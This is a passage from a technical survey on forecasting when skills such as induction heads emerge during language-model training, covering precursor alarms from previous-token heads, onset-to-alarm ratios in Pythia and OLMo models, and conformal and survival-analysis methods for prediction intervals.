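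Models learn skills in a stable order because the skills differ in difficulty, so the order should vary between runs when skills are equally hard. Baherwani and colleagues saw this in a small artificial task where a model had to learn 16 rules of the same type, and the order in which it learned them changed with the random seed.

The order in which skills appear could help with forecasting, because skills that have already appeared can serve as milestones. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. That would require knowing the typical gap between one skill and the next, which a ranking doesn't provide.

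One study came closer to a forecast by predicting the whole accuracy curve of a task it had left out. For each task, it averaged the model's internal state just before the model answered, then predicted the missing curve from the curves of tasks with similar averages. Across nine models, the predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, with typical errors of 7 to 20 percentage points.

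However, while this method could save a developer some testing, it can't yet predict when an onset will happen, because its estimate for a given step uses the other tasks' scores at that same step. The fingerprint also comes only from prompts that the model answers correctly, and there are few or none of those before the onset. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks whose scores hardly moved, so their test can't show whether the method would recognise a skill that the model never learns.

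### Why some dates are tight and others scattered

Results from the Pythia models are puzzling. Howe found that induction appeared between the same two checkpoints in all five series tested, but Baherwani and colleagues found that models in the same family learned to copy digits at widely different points in training.

The timing depends partly on the task. Ordinary text is full of repeated phrases, so training constantly rewards a model for learning to continue them. The test closest to this skill, completing a word that appeared earlier, had an early onset even in the small models. Working out who received something helps predict far fewer tokens.

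The number of questions behind each score also matters, and Baherwani and colleagues dated each onset from a single prompt. In the same fifty runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that average benchmark accuracy was similar across seeds at each size, apart from two runs with sudden spikes in their loss. Individual answers differed considerably, with agreement between two seeds typically about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). A benchmark average can therefore cross a threshold at a predictable time even if the specific questions the model gets right are a matter of chance. Averaging won't make the timing more predictable when every question depends on one skill that a run either has or lacks, like handling the multiple-choice format in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

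Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each attention head searches for the right attention pattern independently, which may explain why larger models, with more heads, are more likely to find it. Suppose each training step has the same small chance of success, with an average wait of 100,000 steps. Then 24% of runs would not have found the pattern by step 143,000, and the successes would be scattered over the whole run. Doubling the number of heads would halve the average wait and cut the failures to 6%. This simple account reproduces the scatter, the failures and the advantage of size. If an onset instead requires a hundred small changes in sequence, their random delays largely average out, and the typical spread is only about 10% of the wait. Nobody has shown which description fits which ability.

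It would also explain why Aoyama and colleagues saw no effect of size, since induction heads may be easy enough to find that extra heads hardly help. But their law covers models with at least 50 million parameters, and the two smallest Pythia sizes have 14 and 31 million. Larger models also aren't always more regular. When van der Wal and colleagues divided training into phases using statistics of the parameters, the 160-million-parameter runs all left the first phase at about step 2,000, but the 410-million-parameter runs left it at widely different times, even without the two outliers.

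Some of the apparent tightness in timing may come from widely spaced checkpoints, as with induction in the Pythia models. Liu and colleagues' checkpoints were even further apart, at about 20 billion tokens. Howe's thirty runs are better evidence of tight timing because the models were tested often enough to reveal the spread. But those were two-layer models trained on a highly repetitive artificial language, an especially favourable setting for induction heads.

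## Using an earlier internal change to date the onset

A forecast based only on training settings gives the same date for every run that shares them, so a forecast for a particular run needs a measurement from inside that run. The best-studied measurement is the strength of the previous-token head, which forms before the induction head that depends on it. In small models, an alarm based on this strength gives useful advance warning, and the warning time is a fairly constant fraction of the time to onset. The evidence for a similar ratio in public language models is much weaker, because their checkpoints are too far apart to show it.

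### Why the previous-token head comes first

An induction head can find its match only if a previous-token head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that in practice several heads of each type can jointly perform its function.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, traced this link in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. For each of three induction heads, Li ranked all the heads in earlier layers by how well their output matched what the induction head responds to. The same previous-token head ranked first for all three. When Li removed the part of that head's attention that distinguishes the token before from the token after, the loss on repeated text rose from 0.52 to 2.24. Doing the same to almost any other head had almost no effect.

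Damaging a finished model shows only that the finished model needs the head, as Barez and colleagues point out. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed how the circuit forms by building the previous-token step into the attention calculation. This allowed induction to form within a single layer, which isn't possible in an ordinary one-layer transformer.

Induction also affects how previous-token heads form. *Patterning* (2026) describes training runs that gave more or less weight to the tokens induction helps to predict. With no weight on those tokens, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With extra weight, they formed earlier and became stronger. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern, so models seem to develop them partly because induction uses them. A rising previous-token score therefore suggests to a forecaster that induction helps predict the training text, unless previous-token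 attention is useful there for some other reason.

### The alarm in thirty runs

Howe's thirty identical runs used an artificial language in which each token's probabilities depended on the token before it, and passages repeated at varying distances. The variation mattered because in an earlier version of the language, a model could copy without an induction head by always looking back the same number of tokens. At every test, Howe measured how strongly the best first-layer head attended to the previous token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The alarm went off when this score reached 0.10.

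The alarm went off before the onset in all thirty runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to the onset. The alarms came in nearly the same order as the onsets, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

The steadiness of the lead is more useful than the ranking. The shortest lead was 825 steps and the longest 1,125, so adding 975 to the step of the alarm would have dated every onset to within 150 steps. The best constant forecast for the same runs misses by up to 875 steps. The 975 figure was derived from these same runs, which makes it look more accurate, but the median lead was similar in new runs. It was 1,012 steps in ten runs of a wider model on less repetitive text and 987.5 in ten runs on a different artificial language.

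For comparison, Howe tried a range of thresholds on the training loss and kept the best, 2.077. Howe chose it after seeing the onsets, which gave the loss an advantage. This rule ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired 25 steps after the onset. The lead was probably short because copying itself lowered the loss, so a loss threshold detects an onset already in progress.

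The onsets were spread over 1,750 steps across seeds, but the time from the previous-token score reaching 0.10 to the onset varied by only 300 steps. Most of the difference between seeds must therefore arise before the score reaches 0.10.

### From a fixed delay to a ratio

Howe had expected the 975-step delay to be the part of the rule most likely to fail in new settings. It held for the wider model and the new language, but not when Howe changed how fast the models learned. Halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between alarm and onset by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35. These changes would stretch a 975-step gap to about 2,200 or 2,300 steps, so a forecast window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm would have ended about halfway through the gap.

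Halving either the batch size or the learning rate more than doubled the gap in steps after the alarm, which rules out two simple explanations. If the model needed a fixed number of updates after the alarm, neither change would affect the gap. If it needed a fixed amount of text, halving the batch size would double the gap, but halving the learning rate would leave it unchanged.

What stayed roughly constant was the alarm's position on the way to the onset. Howe pooled 80 runs with two types of artificial language and various settings, whose onsets differed by up to a factor of three. (Some of them used a combined alarm that also requires early signs of copying.) The median alarm came at 0.843 of the time to the onset, which gives

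$$T \approx \frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{0.843} \approx 1.19\,t_{\text{alarm}}.$$

Howe noticed this ratio only after seeing the data, then tested it on five new runs with a different learning rate. The ratios in those runs were between 1.16 and 1.23.

Suppose a developer trains a model at a steady pace and a capability will appear on day 60. If the ratio holds, the alarm goes off on about day 51 (0.843 × 60 = 50.6). The developer doesn't know the true date, so they multiply 51 by 1.19 and forecast day 61.

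In the middle half of the 80 runs, the alarm came between 0.825 and 0.865 of the way to the onset, so an alarm on day 51 would mean an onset between days 59 and 62. Over all 80 runs the range was 0.739 to 0.898, which would mean an onset between days 57 and 69. That error is modest as a share of the whole run, but the developer cares about the time left after the alarm, which could be anywhere from 6 to 18 days.

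A ratio also gives little warning of early onsets. If a capability arrived on day 10, the alarm would go off on about day 8, leaving a day and a half. The rule assumes that a day of training has the same effect throughout the run. If halving the learning rate on day 51 lengthened the remaining gap as it did in the experiments, the onset would move from day 61 to about day 73. The day 73 estimate is a guess, because Howe changed the learning rate for whole runs, not partway through.

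Nobody has explained the value 0.843. Howe hypothesizes that other patterns in the text compete with induction for the model's updates, so more competition delays everything in proportion. The value also depends on the choice of alarm. If the alarm required a previous-token score of 0.20, it would go off later and the ratio would be closer to 1. So 1.19 applies to this signal, this threshold and these small models, and a developer would have to measure the ratio again for any others.

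### The same order in public models

The previous-token head also appears before induction in the Pythia models, which Howe didn't train. At the last checkpoint before induction appeared, the previous-token score had reached 0.37, about ten times its starting level. The alarm came one to eight checkpoints before the onset. In four of the five Pythia series, it also came before the loss crossed the best threshold that Howe could find in hindsight.

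Howe then fixed the thresholds and applied them to two generations of OLMo models. In the first generation, the previous-token score was 0.43 after 8 billion tokens, when copy advantage was still 0.71 nats. Copy advantage passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion tokens. In OLMo 2, the previous-token score had reached 0.22 at the last checkpoint tested before copying appeared.

These results support the claim that the alarm comes before the onset, but they hardly constrain the ratio of onset to alarm. In OLMo 2, the alarm came by 1 billion tokens and the onset somewhere between 1 and 21 billion, which is consistent with a ratio of 1.19 but also with a ratio of 10.

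*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports that a later OLMo model with a billion parameters had three strong induction heads after 23 billion tokens, but didn't have thirty clear previous-token heads until 117 billion. This doesn't contradict Howe, because induction can work with one previous-token head and the count of thirty measures how common such heads have become. But the wording of a precursor rule matters, because an alarm set at thirty previous-token heads would have gone off long after the onset.

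An alarm on the strongest head can also mislead. In Llama 3 8B, Li found that the head with the highest previous-token score was in the first layer and had little to do with induction. The head that mattered had the second-highest score and was in the middle of the network. This problem doesn't arise in a two-layer model because there is only one layer to watch.

Xu also found a possible earlier signal in the participation ratio of induction heads, which is roughly the number of independent directions a head's output varies in when the prompt changes. In the strongest induction head of the billion-parameter Pythia model, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. Xu counts a head as an induction head once it attends at least 50 times as strongly to the right token as to others, and this head did not do so until the 6.3-billion-token checkpoint.

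Xu counts this as a twelvefold lead, but most of it may come from the choice of checkpoints. This series skipped the checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where another of Xu's measurements shows at least one head already scoring 125, so the lead could be closer to fourfold. Xu chose which heads to follow by looking at the finished model, which a forecaster wouldn't have. The participation ratio also rises in heads that are learning something else, so a forecaster couldn't tell from a rise which capability is coming.

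### Dong's formula for the ratio

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) tries to derive the ratio between precursor and onset from a model of how circuits form. The model is based on the physics of crystals, which start to grow when enough molecules happen to line up at once.

Suppose a circuit has $K$ parts, all of which must line up in the same attempt. Each does so with probability $e^{-\beta}$, where a larger $\beta$ means a harder part. If the parts are independent, an attempt succeeds with probability $e^{-\beta K}$. If training makes $A$ attempts per step, the average wait is

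$$\text{wait} \approx \frac{e^{\beta K}}{A}.$$

The precursor is a circuit with one part, so its average wait is $e^{\beta}/A$. Dividing one wait by the other gives the ratio, which Dong calls a clock:

$$C = e^{\beta (K-1)}.$$

For induction, with a previous-token head and an induction head, $K$ is 2 and the ratio is $e^{\beta}$.

The derivation gives the form of the ratio but not its value. Dong fitted the ratio to five Pythia models and got 1.241, which makes $\beta$ about 0.22. Howe's 1.19 is also a measured value.

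The formula rests on several assumptions. The chance of success must be the same at every step, however long the model has been training, which requires the randomness in training to keep shuffling the model thoroughly. Dong acknowledges that nobody has proved this for transformers. Lining up some of the parts must not count as progress towards lining up the rest, and the parts must line up independently. The number of attempts $A$ must also be the same for the precursor as for the full circuit. Dong defends this by counting the heads in each layer, a number that is constant within a Pythia or OLMo model, and makes the testable prediction that the ratio will differ in models whose layers have different numbers of heads.

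Induction heads don't fit these assumptions well. The derivation treats each part lining up as a rare event, but with $\beta$ at 0.22, it happens in about 80% of attempts. Dong takes the low value to mean that most of a circuit forms in easy stages in real models, with little blind searching. In an artificial task with no partial credit, one extra part made the wait at least 11 times as long.

A constant chance of success would also scatter the onsets widely. Among thirty such runs, the last onset would typically take more than a hundred times as long as the first. In Howe's thirty runs, it took 1.31 times as long. In Dong's own experiments, the waits varied as widely as the theory predicts when the circuit was hard to form, but by only about 7% when it was easy. Induction heads look like the easy case, where the derivation doesn't apply, which may explain the narrow spread in Howe's runs.

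This is also in tension with another of Dong's findings, that the wait depends only on the number of missing parts. Once the previous-token head exists, induction is missing one part. If the two parts are equally hard, the missing part should take about as long as the previous-token head did, and the ratio should be near 2.

Dong checks this against one other circuit, which identifies which of two people in a sentence received something. Experiments that disabled one head at a time suggested that this circuit has four parts, and its ratio was 2.1. That implies a $\beta$ of 0.25, close to the 0.22 for induction. The agreement is interesting, but it involves only two circuits, and Dong made the comparison after the results were known.

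The main evidence is a set of forecasts for six other Pythia models, five trained on text with duplicates removed and one with a billion parameters. Dong made these forecasts with the ratio fixed at 1.241. All six fell within the 25% margin set in advance, with a median error of 5%. Dong then measured a ratio of 1.244 in a billion-parameter OLMo model.

### What the Pythia checkpoints can show

The forecasts are less impressive given how Dong dated the two events. Using public checkpoints, Dong dated each event to the point where its score first passed 0.5. Where that point fell between two checkpoints, Dong estimated it by interpolating on a logarithmic scale of steps. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 and none in between, as Baherwani and colleagues describe.

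Li measured the previous-token score in the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and Howe measured the induction score. Both scores pass 0.5 in that gap.

| Score | Step 512 | Step 1,000 | Estimated crossing of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0.37 | 0.95 | step 595 |
| Induction | 0.019 | 0.93 | step 729 |

If a score is $a$ at step 512 and $b$ at step 1,000, the estimated crossing is

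$$t = 512 \left(\frac{1000}{512}\right)^{(0.5-a)/(b-a)}.$$

The ratio of the two estimates is 1.23, or 1.24 with linear interpolation. So four readings, none taken between steps 512 and 1,000, are enough to reproduce Dong's constant almost exactly.

Those readings don't show exactly when either score passed 0.5. If the previous-token score passed it at step 530 and the induction score at step 980, the true ratio would be 1.85. If they passed it at steps 900 and 920, the true ratio would be 1.02. The method would give 1.23 in both cases, as long as the readings at the two checkpoints were the same.

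The forecasts also had little chance of failing. With the previous-token crossing estimated at step 595, the clock puts the induction crossing at step 738. That forecast would be within 25% of any estimated induction crossing between steps 591 and 984, which covers nearly all of the gap that was left. The estimate would fall in that range as long as the induction score at step 1,000 was above about 0.51. A score between 0.7 and 1 would put the estimated crossing between steps 711 and 821, and the forecast would be off by about 10% at most.

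The calculation uses readings from only some of the models, but the others appear to behave the same way. All five series that Howe tested, with and without duplicate text, gained induction in this gap. In Xu's measurements of the billion-parameter model, the highest induction score of any head rose from 3.9 at step 512 to 125 by step 1,000. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also reports that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 in seven Pythia models.

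Dong tested whether the result depended on the method by using thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 and both types of interpolation. The median error stayed between 4.4% and 13%. But these tests use the same checkpoints, so they can't recover the missing timing. The ratio also changes with the threshold, and at 0.7 the readings in the table give a ratio of 1.13.

Forecasts based on the previous-token head had an error of 8.7%, compared with 42.5% for forecasts based on 200 randomly chosen heads. This shows that the previous-token head is informative but not that the ratio is right, because a head that changes in the same gap as the onset will give better forecasts than one that doesn't, whatever the true ratio. A stricter test would compare the head's forecasts with a constant forecast that gives every held-out model the average onset of the five fitted ones. The constant forecast might be just as accurate,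 since the Pythia models share a batch size and context size and reach such similar scores at step 512.

The agreement with OLMo may have the same weakness. In Howe's measurements, the first OLMo model had a previous-token score of 0.43 after 8 billion tokens and could copy by 12 billion. If Dong's readings were similar, both scores probably passed 0.5 between those two checkpoints, and the ratio could only have been between 1 and 1.5. The match between 1.244 and 1.241 would then be much weaker evidence than it appears.

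Howe's ratio of 1.19 does not confirm Dong's 1.24, because Howe's alarm goes off at a previous-token score of 0.10 and Dong's at 0.5, and the two define the onset differently. Howe's ratio has much better support because it comes from runs with frequent tests, but those runs used small models and artificial text.

Retraining a small Pythia model for its first 1,000 steps, 0.7% of the full run, would take little compute. Saving a checkpoint every ten steps and repeating the run with several seeds and batch sizes would show directly whether the ratio is steady on real text.

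The ratio is clearly not constant for capabilities that arrive later, which are easier to date. Dong tested whether Pythia models could learn a made-up labelling rule from a few examples in the prompt. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters could do it by about step 3,900, roughly five times as late as induction. The 160-million-parameter model could do it by about step 12,400, roughly 17 times as late, and the 70-million-parameter model never could. Induction came first in every model but was little help in predicting when or whether this ability would follow.

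*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* points to a similarly long gap. Function-vector heads, which pick up the task from the examples in a prompt, appeared at around step 16,000 in the Pythia models, and some of them seem to develop from induction heads. A developer could use induction heads as an early sign of function-vector heads, but would need to measure a new ratio in models of the right size.

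### Can anyone predict the alarm?

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that some changes inside a transformer happen without warning. They studied a one-layer network that must output the previous token at each position, which is what a previous-token head does.

Their theory compares two attention patterns, one that spreads attention evenly over the whole sequence and one that attends only to the previous token. For each amount of training data, they calculated which pattern best balances fitting the data against keeping the parameters small. Even attention is better with few training sequences, the two are equally good at about 300, and the previous-token pattern is better beyond that. The patterns in between are worse than either, so the best solution jumps from one to the other. Physicists call this a first-order transition, as when water freezes.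 Networks trained in the ordinary way followed the prediction closely.

The jump comes from softmax, the step in standard attention that turns raw scores into shares adding up to one. In linear attention, a simpler version without that step, the network first learned to attend evenly, then shifted gradually towards the previous token as the data increased, and a monitor could follow that shift. Lavie and colleagues conclude that with softmax there is "no precursor signal", and that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities".

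Their theory includes a formula for how much data the jump requires, which grows roughly as $L\,(\ln L)^2$, where $L$ is the sequence length. Going from 25 tokens to 50 would about triple the data needed. The jump is therefore predictable from the settings, much as Aoyama and colleagues' law predicts induction heads from batch and context size. Under the theory, the jump is "unpredictable" only in the sense that watching the network would not reveal it in advance.

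Dong calls the clock's forecasts "a direct counterexample" to this conclusion, but they would not be one even if they were sound. Lavie and colleagues describe the previous-token head, which is the alarm. The clock starts once that head has formed and forecasts when the onset will follow. The onset could come a predictable interval after the alarm even if nobody can predict the alarm.

Howe's thirty runs fit this pattern. The alarm came at quite different steps in different runs, but the wait after it was nearly the same in all of them. The early rise in copy advantage did not indicate which runs would be first. Li also looked for an earlier warning by checking whether the weights of the future previous-token head stood out before it formed, and found that they did not. On Li's measure, the head was in the bottom 4% of heads at step 512, when it was partly formed, and in the top tenth by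 step 1,000. This is only one measure, and the checkpoints were far enough apart that they could have missed a signal that appeared shortly before the head formed.

The theory also varies the amount of data, not the training time. Each point on its curve is a separate network trained to completion on its own set of sequences, so a jump in the curve doesn't mean that a single network changes instantly. The previous-token scores of 0.22, 0.37 and 0.43 in the public models show partly formed heads. An alarm at 0.10 works because the previous-token head takes time to form, and the induction head takes more time after that.

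If the alarm is unpredictable, this method can give only limited notice. Before the alarm, a forecaster can use only the onsets of earlier runs, which in Howe's experiment leaves a range of 1,750 steps. After the alarm, the range shrinks to 300 steps, but about five-sixths of the time to the onset has already passed. Watching the previous-token score more closely or lowering the alarm threshold might give slightly more notice, at the risk of reacting to noise.

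Lavie and colleagues leave the two-layer case open, including whether the induction head also forms abruptly once the previous-token head is in place. An abrupt second step wouldn't necessarily make the forecast wrong, since copying appeared abruptly in Howe's runs and was still on time. The forecast would fail if the delay before the second step varied widely from run to run, which could happen in larger models or for harder capabilities.

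## Putting intervals on the forecast and checking them

A forecast date will nearly always be off, and a developer who plans around it needs to know how far off it could be. The simplest way to find out is to apply the same forecasting rule to runs whose onsets are already known and measure the errors. Split-conformal prediction turns those errors into an interval with guaranteed coverage, provided the new run resembles the old ones. The guarantee holds however bad the forecasting rule is, but it is weaker than it sounds when there are only a handful of runs.

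### From past errors to an interval

The forecaster first fixes a rule, then applies it to $n$ finished runs that played no part in choosing it. These are the calibration runs. For each one, the forecaster records how many steps the forecast missed by, then sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the interval may miss a share $\alpha$ of onsets, its half-width is the error at rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

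where the brackets mean rounding up. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give this recipe for predictions of any kind.

Howe used it on the thirty identical runs, with 15 for calibration and 15 for testing. The rule predicted the onset 975 steps after the previous-token alarm. For a 90% interval, the rank is $\lceil 16 \times 0.9 \rceil = \lceil 14.4 \rceil = 15$, so the half-width is the largest of the 15 calibration errors, which was 150 steps. The interval therefore runs from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

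The formula uses $n+1$ because the new run's error is ranked together with those of the 15 calibration runs, making 16 errors in all. If nothing sets the new run apart from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank, so it is the largest with probability 1/16. The interval therefore contains the onset with probability 15/16, or about 94%. This argument doesn't depend on the size or distribution of the errors.

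For a 95% interval the rank would be $\lceil 15.2 \rceil = 16$, but there are only 15 calibration errors, so the only interval that keeps the guarantee is infinitely wide. The table gives the rank for several numbers of runs.

| Calibration runs | 80% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 | 9 | not possible |
| 15 | 13 | 15 | not possible |
| 19 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| 39 | 32 | 36 | 38 |

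A 99% interval needs at least 99 runs. This limit matters more for onsets than for most predictions because each training run supplies only one onset per capability. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) puts conformal 90% intervals on unmeasured benchmark scores, but it uses 2,604 known scores from 84 models.

Sometimes only one end of the interval matters. *ERGo* (2026) uses the upper end of a conformal interval to choose the epoch (pass through the training data) at which to switch from full training to a method that uses fewer computing resources. This avoids switching too soon. For a dangerous capability, the lower end matters more because the harm comes from the capability appearing earlier than expected.

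### When the new run is different

The guarantee requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change any of the probabilities. Runs that differ only in their seeds meet this condition, but a run with a different learning rate doesn't. Halving the learning rate moved Howe's onsets far outside the interval. Without exchangeability, no level of coverage is guaranteed, and forecasters can't detect the problem from the calibration errors.

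Even with exchangeable runs, the guarantee applies only on average. Suppose a lab uses its usual batch size in nine runs out of ten and a smaller one in the tenth. Intervals that cover every onset in the usual-batch runs and none in the small-batch runs still have 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating each group separately, but a 90% interval then needs at least nine runs in every group.

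Coverage also depends on which calibration runs the forecaster happened to draw. A set that includes one large error gives a wide interval that catches nearly everything, while an unlucky set contains only small errors. The 94% above is the average over all such sets. For 15 runs at a 90% target, the probability that the true coverage is below $c$ works out as

$$P(\text{coverage} < c) = c^{15}.$$

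There is a 21% chance that the interval's actual coverage is below 90% and a 5% chance that it is below 82%. With 1,000 calibration runs, the coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues argue in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) that small samples call for a guarantee about the coverage of the particular interval computed, rather than about average coverage. A forecaster who uses the largest calibration error as the interval's margin and wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage needs 29 calibration runs, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05.

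### Howe's coverage tests

Howe tested the intervals on the 15 held-out runs and then on three new settings. For the new settings, Howe published the rule before training the runs and scored it once. The last column of the table, calculated from the counts, gives the lowest true coverage that would still produce a result this good 5% of the time.

| Test | Onsets covered | Compatible with coverage as low as |
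|---|---|---|
| Held-out runs, same settings | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate, ratio rule | 5 of 5 | 55% |

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. The interval's half-width was the largest calibration error, so all 15 test runs fall inside whenever the largest of the thirty errors comes from a calibration run. Ignoring ties, that happens half the time, however accurate the rule is. The test runs may also have influenced the 975-step centre.

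The frozen tests are more informative because the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to new settings, so coverage could have fallen sharply, but it didn't. However, Howe's pass mark for the wider model was seven out of ten, which an interval with 60% coverage would reach 38% of the time. If the true coverage was the same in both ten-run tests, their combined 19 out of 20 is compatible with any coverage above about 78%. Ruling out coverage below 90% would take 29 hits without a miss.

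The last test used a wider interval, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, which is roughly the full range that Howe had seen in 80 earlier runs. After an alarm at step 5,500, this interval runs from step 6,105 to step 7,480. That is 1,375 steps, more than four times the 300 steps for the fixed delay, but the ratio rule can still work when the learning rate changes.

### Width and lead time

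In Howe's thirty runs, the alarm narrows the range of possible onsets from 1,750 steps to 300, but this comparison somewhat overstates the alarm's benefit for late runs. If the onset comes at step 7,400, the latest in those runs, the alarm goes off at about step 6,425. By then, a forecaster without the alarm also knows that the onset hasn't happened yet, which leaves a range of 975 steps. The alarm therefore narrows the range about threefold instead of sixfold.

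Coverage does not measure lead time. Howe built intervals the same way around the training-loss threshold, and they also covered the onsets, even though the lead was much shorter. Even a rule that picks dates at random can have good coverage, because its large calibration errors produce very wide intervals.

### Other ways to build the interval

Snell and colleagues used posterior sampling to draw parameters for the emergence law. This method can give an interval without any calibration runs, which helps a lab training one large model. But the coverage depends on having the right curve and the right description of the noise, and only two of their four intervals contained the onset.

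The bootstrap refits the forecast to many resampled copies of the data. Candès, Lei and Ren (2021) warn in *Conformalized Survival Analysis* that applying it blindly can be unreliable, because it rests on implicit modelling assumptions and is only valid for large samples. Resampling 15 runs can't produce an error larger than the largest one seen. Refitting also measures only the uncertainty in the fitted curve, not the chance variation that will make a new run depart from even a perfect curve.

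Quantile regression estimates the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval it fits one curve that 5% of onsets should fall below and another that 95% should fall below. Each curve $q$ minimises the pinball loss,

$$\ell_\gamma(q, T) = \begin{cases} \gamma\,(T - q) & \text{if } T > q \\ (1-\gamma)(q - T) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.05 or 0.95. At 0.95, each step by which the curve is too early costs 19 times as much as a step by which it is too late, so the fit moves the curve up until only about 5% of onsets lie above it. The interval can be wider for some runs than for others, for example when the alarm comes late. With 15 runs, though, fewer than one onset should lie beyond each curve, so very little data determines where the curves go.

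A forecaster can combine any of these methods with conformal calibration. For quantile regression, Angelopoulos and Bates define a calibration run's error as the distance from its onset to the nearest end of the fitted interval, counted as negative if the onset is inside. The forecaster then moves both ends outwards by the error at rank $k$, or inwards if that error is negative. This corrects the width of every interval by the same amount, so the original method still determines how the width varies between runs.

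### Runs that never cross

All thirty of Howe's runs reached their onset, so the error of every forecast was known. When some runs never cross the threshold, leaving them out makes onsets look earlier and more certain than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study before the event it tracks, and their methods also work for training runs.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the probability that the onset has not happened by step $t$:

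$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{r_i}\right).$$

Here $t_i$ is the step of the $i$th onset, and $r_i$ is the number of runs that were still training without an onset just before that step. (If two onsets share a step, the 1 becomes a 2.) A stopped run counts in $r_i$ only until it stops.

Seven of the ten invented runs used earlier to forecast from the settings alone reached their onset between steps 20,000 and 98,000. If the developer had stopped two of the other three early, at steps 30,000 and 60,000, and let the third continue to step 143,000, the values of $r_i$ would be 10, 9, 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2. These give a 15% chance of no onset by step 143,000. Counting both stopped runs as having no onset by then would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 12.5%.

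This estimate assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its prospects. If the developer stopped those two runs because they looked hopeless, 15% is too low. The method also has trouble using measurements taken during a run. Candès and colleagues point out that it needs enough events in every subgroup, so it can't produce a separate curve for every possible alarm step.

A conformal lower bound is a step that the onset will come after with at least a stated probability. If a run stopped before its onset, the simplest version treats the stopping step as the onset. Since the true onset must be later, this can only make the bound too early. In the ten invented runs, the earliest recorded step is 20,000, so an eleventh run has at least a 10 in 11 chance of an onset after that.

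If many runs stopped early, this bound will be much too cautious. Candès and colleagues therefore keep only the runs with a large enough training budget and weight them to represent all the runs. This requires knowing the budget of every run, including those that crossed, which is easy when a developer sets a fixed number of steps in advance. *Training-Set Conditionally Valid Prediction Sets with Right-Censored Data* (Si and Qiu, 2025) gives lower bounds for cases where the budget is unknown for runs that crossed.

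Upper bounds are harder to set because some runs may never cross the threshold. With ten runs, a 90% upper bound is the tenth-earliest onset, which doesn't exist if three of the runs never crossed. The interval then has to include the possibility that the capability doesn't appear during the run being forecast.

A forecaster following a run also wants to update the interval as measurements come in. Wang, Levis and colleagues (2026) do this for patients who have not had the event by a chosen time, in *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*. They fit a model to the patients' histories up to that time, then adjust its intervals until they cover the target share of later events. They give more weight to some patients with known event times, to stand in for similar patients who left the study. In simulations with 1,000 cases, coverage was close to the 90%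 target, and the intervals were up to 75% shorter than those based only on information from the start.

The weights work only if every event had some chance of being observed, and a capability that would appear after the training budget runs out has no such chance.

*Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (Carvisiglia, Ranciati and Signorelli, 2026) shows that upper bounds can be much less reliable than lower bounds. In one of its hardest simulations, with 1,500 patients and heavy censoring, 90% lower bounds were correct 91% of the time, but 90% upper bounds were correct only 44%. The two-sided intervals still had 88% coverage, partly because some had no upper end. When Carvisiglia and colleagues cut those off at the last observed event, coverage fell to 70%. For training runs with many missing onsets, "not before step 20,000" is therefore a safer forecast than "by step 100,000".

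### Rolling conformal prediction

Split-conformal prediction leaves less data for building the forecasting rule, because runs reserved for calibration can't also be used to build it. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, September 2026) describes a way around this for models that learn from a stream of examples. The current model predicts each new example before training on it, so the same example can be used for both calibration and training.

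To decide whether a possible answer to the next example is plausible, the method compares its error with that of every past example. Each comparison uses the model as it was when that past example arrived. For a 90% target, the method rejects an answer whose error is larger in about 90% or more of the comparisons.

Because the model keeps changing, the guaranteed coverage is $1 - 2\alpha$, so a nominal 90% prediction set is guaranteed at least 80% coverage. Cheng and colleagues prove that this guarantee can't be improved without further assumptions, though coverage approaches 90% if the model's ranking of examples stabilizes. Measured coverage was close to the target in linear regression, logistic regression and one pass through 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

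The method predicts the answer to the next example, such as which digit an image contains, not when an onset will occur. It also assumes that the examples are exchangeable, but a run's successive test scores are not, because they climb. Each run also has only one onset per capability to learn from. Cheng and colleagues leave handling time-dependent data and using the method to detect grokking and other transitions to future work.

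A lab could in principle treat whole runs as the stream, forecasting each one and then using its onset to improve the rule. It would not need to set any runs aside, but after thirty runs the guaranteed coverage of a 90% interval would be about 83%. Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

### Scoring width and misses together

Judging forecasts by coverage alone favours wide intervals, and judging them by width alone favours narrow ones. The interval score combines the two. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ and an onset at $T$, it is

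$$(U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(L - T,\ 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(T - U,\ 0),$$

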